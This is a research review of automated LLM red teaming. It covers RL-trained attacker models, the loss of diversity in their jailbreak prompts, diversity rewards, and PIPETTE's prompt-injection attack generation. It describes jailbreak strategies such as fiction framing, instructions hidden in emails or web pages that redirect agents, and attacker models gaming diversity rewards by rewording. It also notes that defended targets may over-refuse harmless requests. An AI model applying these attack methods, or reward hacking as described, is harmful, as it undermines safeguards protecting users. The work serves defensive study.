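If the rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss is zero when the attacker writes the first prompt three times as often as the second, and $Z$ cancels out. Kwon and colleagues prove that the new loss has the same optimum, because its average is twice the variance of $\log\pi-\log R$, which is zero only if $\pi$ is proportional to $R$. They also skip pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise, and set the reward to zero for any prompt whose least likely words are too improbable under a reference model.

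The fluency filter mattered at least as much as the new pairwise loss. With the older loss, using the filter instead of a penalty for diverging from the reference model raised the count from 14 groups to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and skipping near-ties raised it to 121.

Kwon and colleagues also trained copies of the target to refuse one method's attacks, then attacked each copy with other methods. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

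| Attacks the target trained to refuse | GFlowNet attacks | Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 92.6% |
| GFlowNet | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 0.03% | 0.75% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 64.1% | 83.2% |

Stable-GFlowNet's attacks covered almost all the weaknesses that GFlowNet found, but GFlowNet's attacks did not do the same for Stable-GFlowNet's. The defence based on Rainbow Teaming stopped few attacks from either method, although its prompts had formed more groups than GFlowNet's. Those prompts varied within a preset grid, and evidently did not cover the weaknesses that the trained attackers exploited. A target trained to refuse attacks may also refuse harmless requests, which these success rates do not measure.

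Sinha and colleagues aim for the same proportional distribution within ordinary reinforcement learning. They divide each outcome's reward by its current probability, $\tilde r(o)=r(o)/p(o)$, which removes the factor that makes common outcomes grow fastest. They estimate $p(o)$ by counting how often each outcome appears in a group of samples. If 12 of 16 samples are attack A, the other four are attack B, and all succeed with a raw reward of 1, each A gets a reward of 1.33 and each B gets 4. On a small grid with four equally good goals, this method recovered all four, while two methods with entropy rewards settled on one.

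Sinha and colleagues did not test the fix on red teaming, and it would not transfer directly. Two long prompts are almost never identical, so each would count as its own outcome and receive the same scaling. Before applying the fix, someone would have to define which prompts count as the same attack.

### Does retraining the target keep the attacker varied?

Tava, who updated the defender in every round, used an attacker with 14 billion parameters and a smaller defender. For every harmful request the attacker writes 16 prompts, and a judge marks each one as a success (1) or a failure (0). The training signal for prompt $i$ is

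$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is its mark, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 succeed, every signal is zero. The objective contains no reward for variety.

After 24 attacker updates, Attack Diversity Retention, the share of its initial spread that the attacker keeps, was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Meanwhile, the share of requests for which the attacker's first prompt worked on the original defender rose from 0–4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. The length-matched scores also fell, to between 0.68 and 0.72.

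The mix of strategies varied more between runs. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical case made up none of the untrained attacker's 20 successes but 63% of those in the last three updates. Their share reached 79% in the first run. In the third run, successes were spread across four strategies, with none above 32%, although the retention score was the same. Prompts can therefore become more alike in wording while the attacker keeps several strategies.

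Tava stopped training early, after seeing that the scores had fallen below his threshold of 0.75. Checks after four and eight rounds had not met the criterion for reduced diversity. Because he chose the stopping point based on the scores, the final confidence intervals are somewhat optimistic, though the decline was similar in all three runs.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then compared three versions with the same random seed. One version included the frozen defender that the earlier runs lacked.

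| Version | Retention after 12 updates | Retention after 24 updates | First below 0.75 | Prompts that succeed after 24 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender updated | 0.891 | 0.552 | Update 16 | 83.7% |
| Defender frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | Update 10 | 67.3% |
| Defender updated, attacker's step size halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | Update 19 | 53.4% |

Updating the defender delayed the narrowing by about six attacker updates but did not prevent it. Slower learning alone does not explain the delay. When 40% to 50% of prompts were succeeding, retention averaged 0.93 with an updated defender and 0.68 with a frozen one. Once 70% or more were succeeding, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51.

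Each version ran only once, so chance may explain part of the delay. The first two versions were identical until the first defender update, yet their retention scores already differed by 0.16 at that point. The comparison after 24 updates is exploratory, because Tava extended the runs after seeing the results after 12.

The records of individual prompts match what the two-attack example predicts. Late in training, 80% to 92% of the prompts written against the frozen defender began with the same four words. Prompts with this opening succeeded 60% of the time. The others succeeded 47% of the time, but the attacker had almost stopped using them. If those rates had stayed the same, using the common opening for only half of the prompts would have lowered the overall success rate by about five percentage points.

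The success-only reward is therefore the most likely source of the narrowing. Successful prompts were more alike than the full set of prompts in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. Prompts that resembled an earlier success were 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed, whether or not the defender had just been updated. Tava did not change the reward, so the experiment does not prove that the reward caused the narrowing.

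The defender's updates were also small, at about 12 optimisation steps each, and stronger retraining might preserve more variety. But in the chatbot experiment, the version without diversity measures also replayed old attacks and trained its discriminator until it reached a set accuracy or a step limit. Its generator still tended to give the same replies across conversations.

### What a diversity reward compares

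Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) tested an explicit diversity reward in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter attacker on one set of goals and tested it on others. Each instruction to the attacker names a goal, a specific example and a suggested way to disguise the request, so much of the variety comes from the 36,220 different training instructions. Without a diversity reward, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on its training goals, up from 34% before training. Its successful prompts were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

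Padmakumar and colleagues collected prompts from the untrained model, then gave the attacker a diversity reward for prompts unlike those in the collection. In one configuration, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on its training goals but more often on new ones, and its successful prompts became more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same reward to their best configuration, training broke down and the attacker very rarely succeeded, even on its training goals.

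The design of the diversity reward may explain both results. It compares each prompt with a fixed collection, not with the attacker's other prompts, so an attacker could earn it by repeating one unusual prompt. It is also added to the success reward, so a failed prompt can still earn some reward for being different. The two rewards had equal weight, and Padmakumar and colleagues lacked the computing power to try other weights. All their results come from single runs.

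*PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, web pages or other outside data that an AI agent reads, so that the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's. It examines two existing red-teaming methods with diversity regularisers. RL-Hammer rewards differences between attacks, measured by word overlap or embedding distance. Its designers had reported that the attacker satisfied these rewards by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text, while reusing the same strategy. PISmith uses an entropy bonus that shrinks as soon as enough attacks succeed.

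PIPETTE's own regulariser works on strategies. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The method then finds a small set of basic strategies, called a dictionary, whose combinations reproduce these descriptions. To score a new attack $d$, it picks the dictionary strategies that best match it, and a language model grades how fully they explain the attack. The result is an explainability score, $ES$, between 0 and 1. The reward is

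$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-ES(\mathbf D,d))$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $\mathbf D$ is the dictionary. A reworded copy of a known strategy earns almost nothing, and because the formula multiplies by $s$, a failed attack earns nothing however unusual it is. The program rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies in it. Otherwise the attacker could return to an abandoned strategy and collect the reward again, as a cycling GAN returns to old modes.

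He and colleagues used the explainability score to look for collapse in the existing methods. At each point in training, they built a dictionary from all the attacks found so far and checked how well it explained a separate family of attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on one target model and 0.35 on the other, and PISmith's stalled or declined early. PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77.

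They then trained agents on each method's attacks, by reinforcement learning (RL) and by supervised training on recorded correct behaviour, and tested the agents against three attacks absent from training. The table gives the success rate of the most successful unseen attack and the share of training tasks on which each method had found a working attack.

| Source of training attacks | Tasks compromised, Qwen | Qwen, RL | Qwen, supervised | Tasks compromised, Llama | Llama, RL | Llama, supervised |
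|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| PIPETTE | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith compromised twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen, but the agent trained on PISmith's attacks by reinforcement learning was far easier to fool. He et al. conclude that a high success rate in red teaming does not guarantee a robust defence. The test had only 40 tasks, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. In the other three settings PISmith and RL-Hammer differ by only one or two tasks, so the evidence for this conclusion comes mostly from the large gap on Qwen.

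PIPETTE's lead is more consistent, and it beats the better of its two rivals by three to six tasks in every setting. Part of this lead may come from its larger training sets, since it collected the most attacks. The agents did not become safe simply by refusing to work. After supervised training on PIPETTE's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 61.9% to 58.8% on Qwen, although it fell from 40.2% to 29.9% on Llama.
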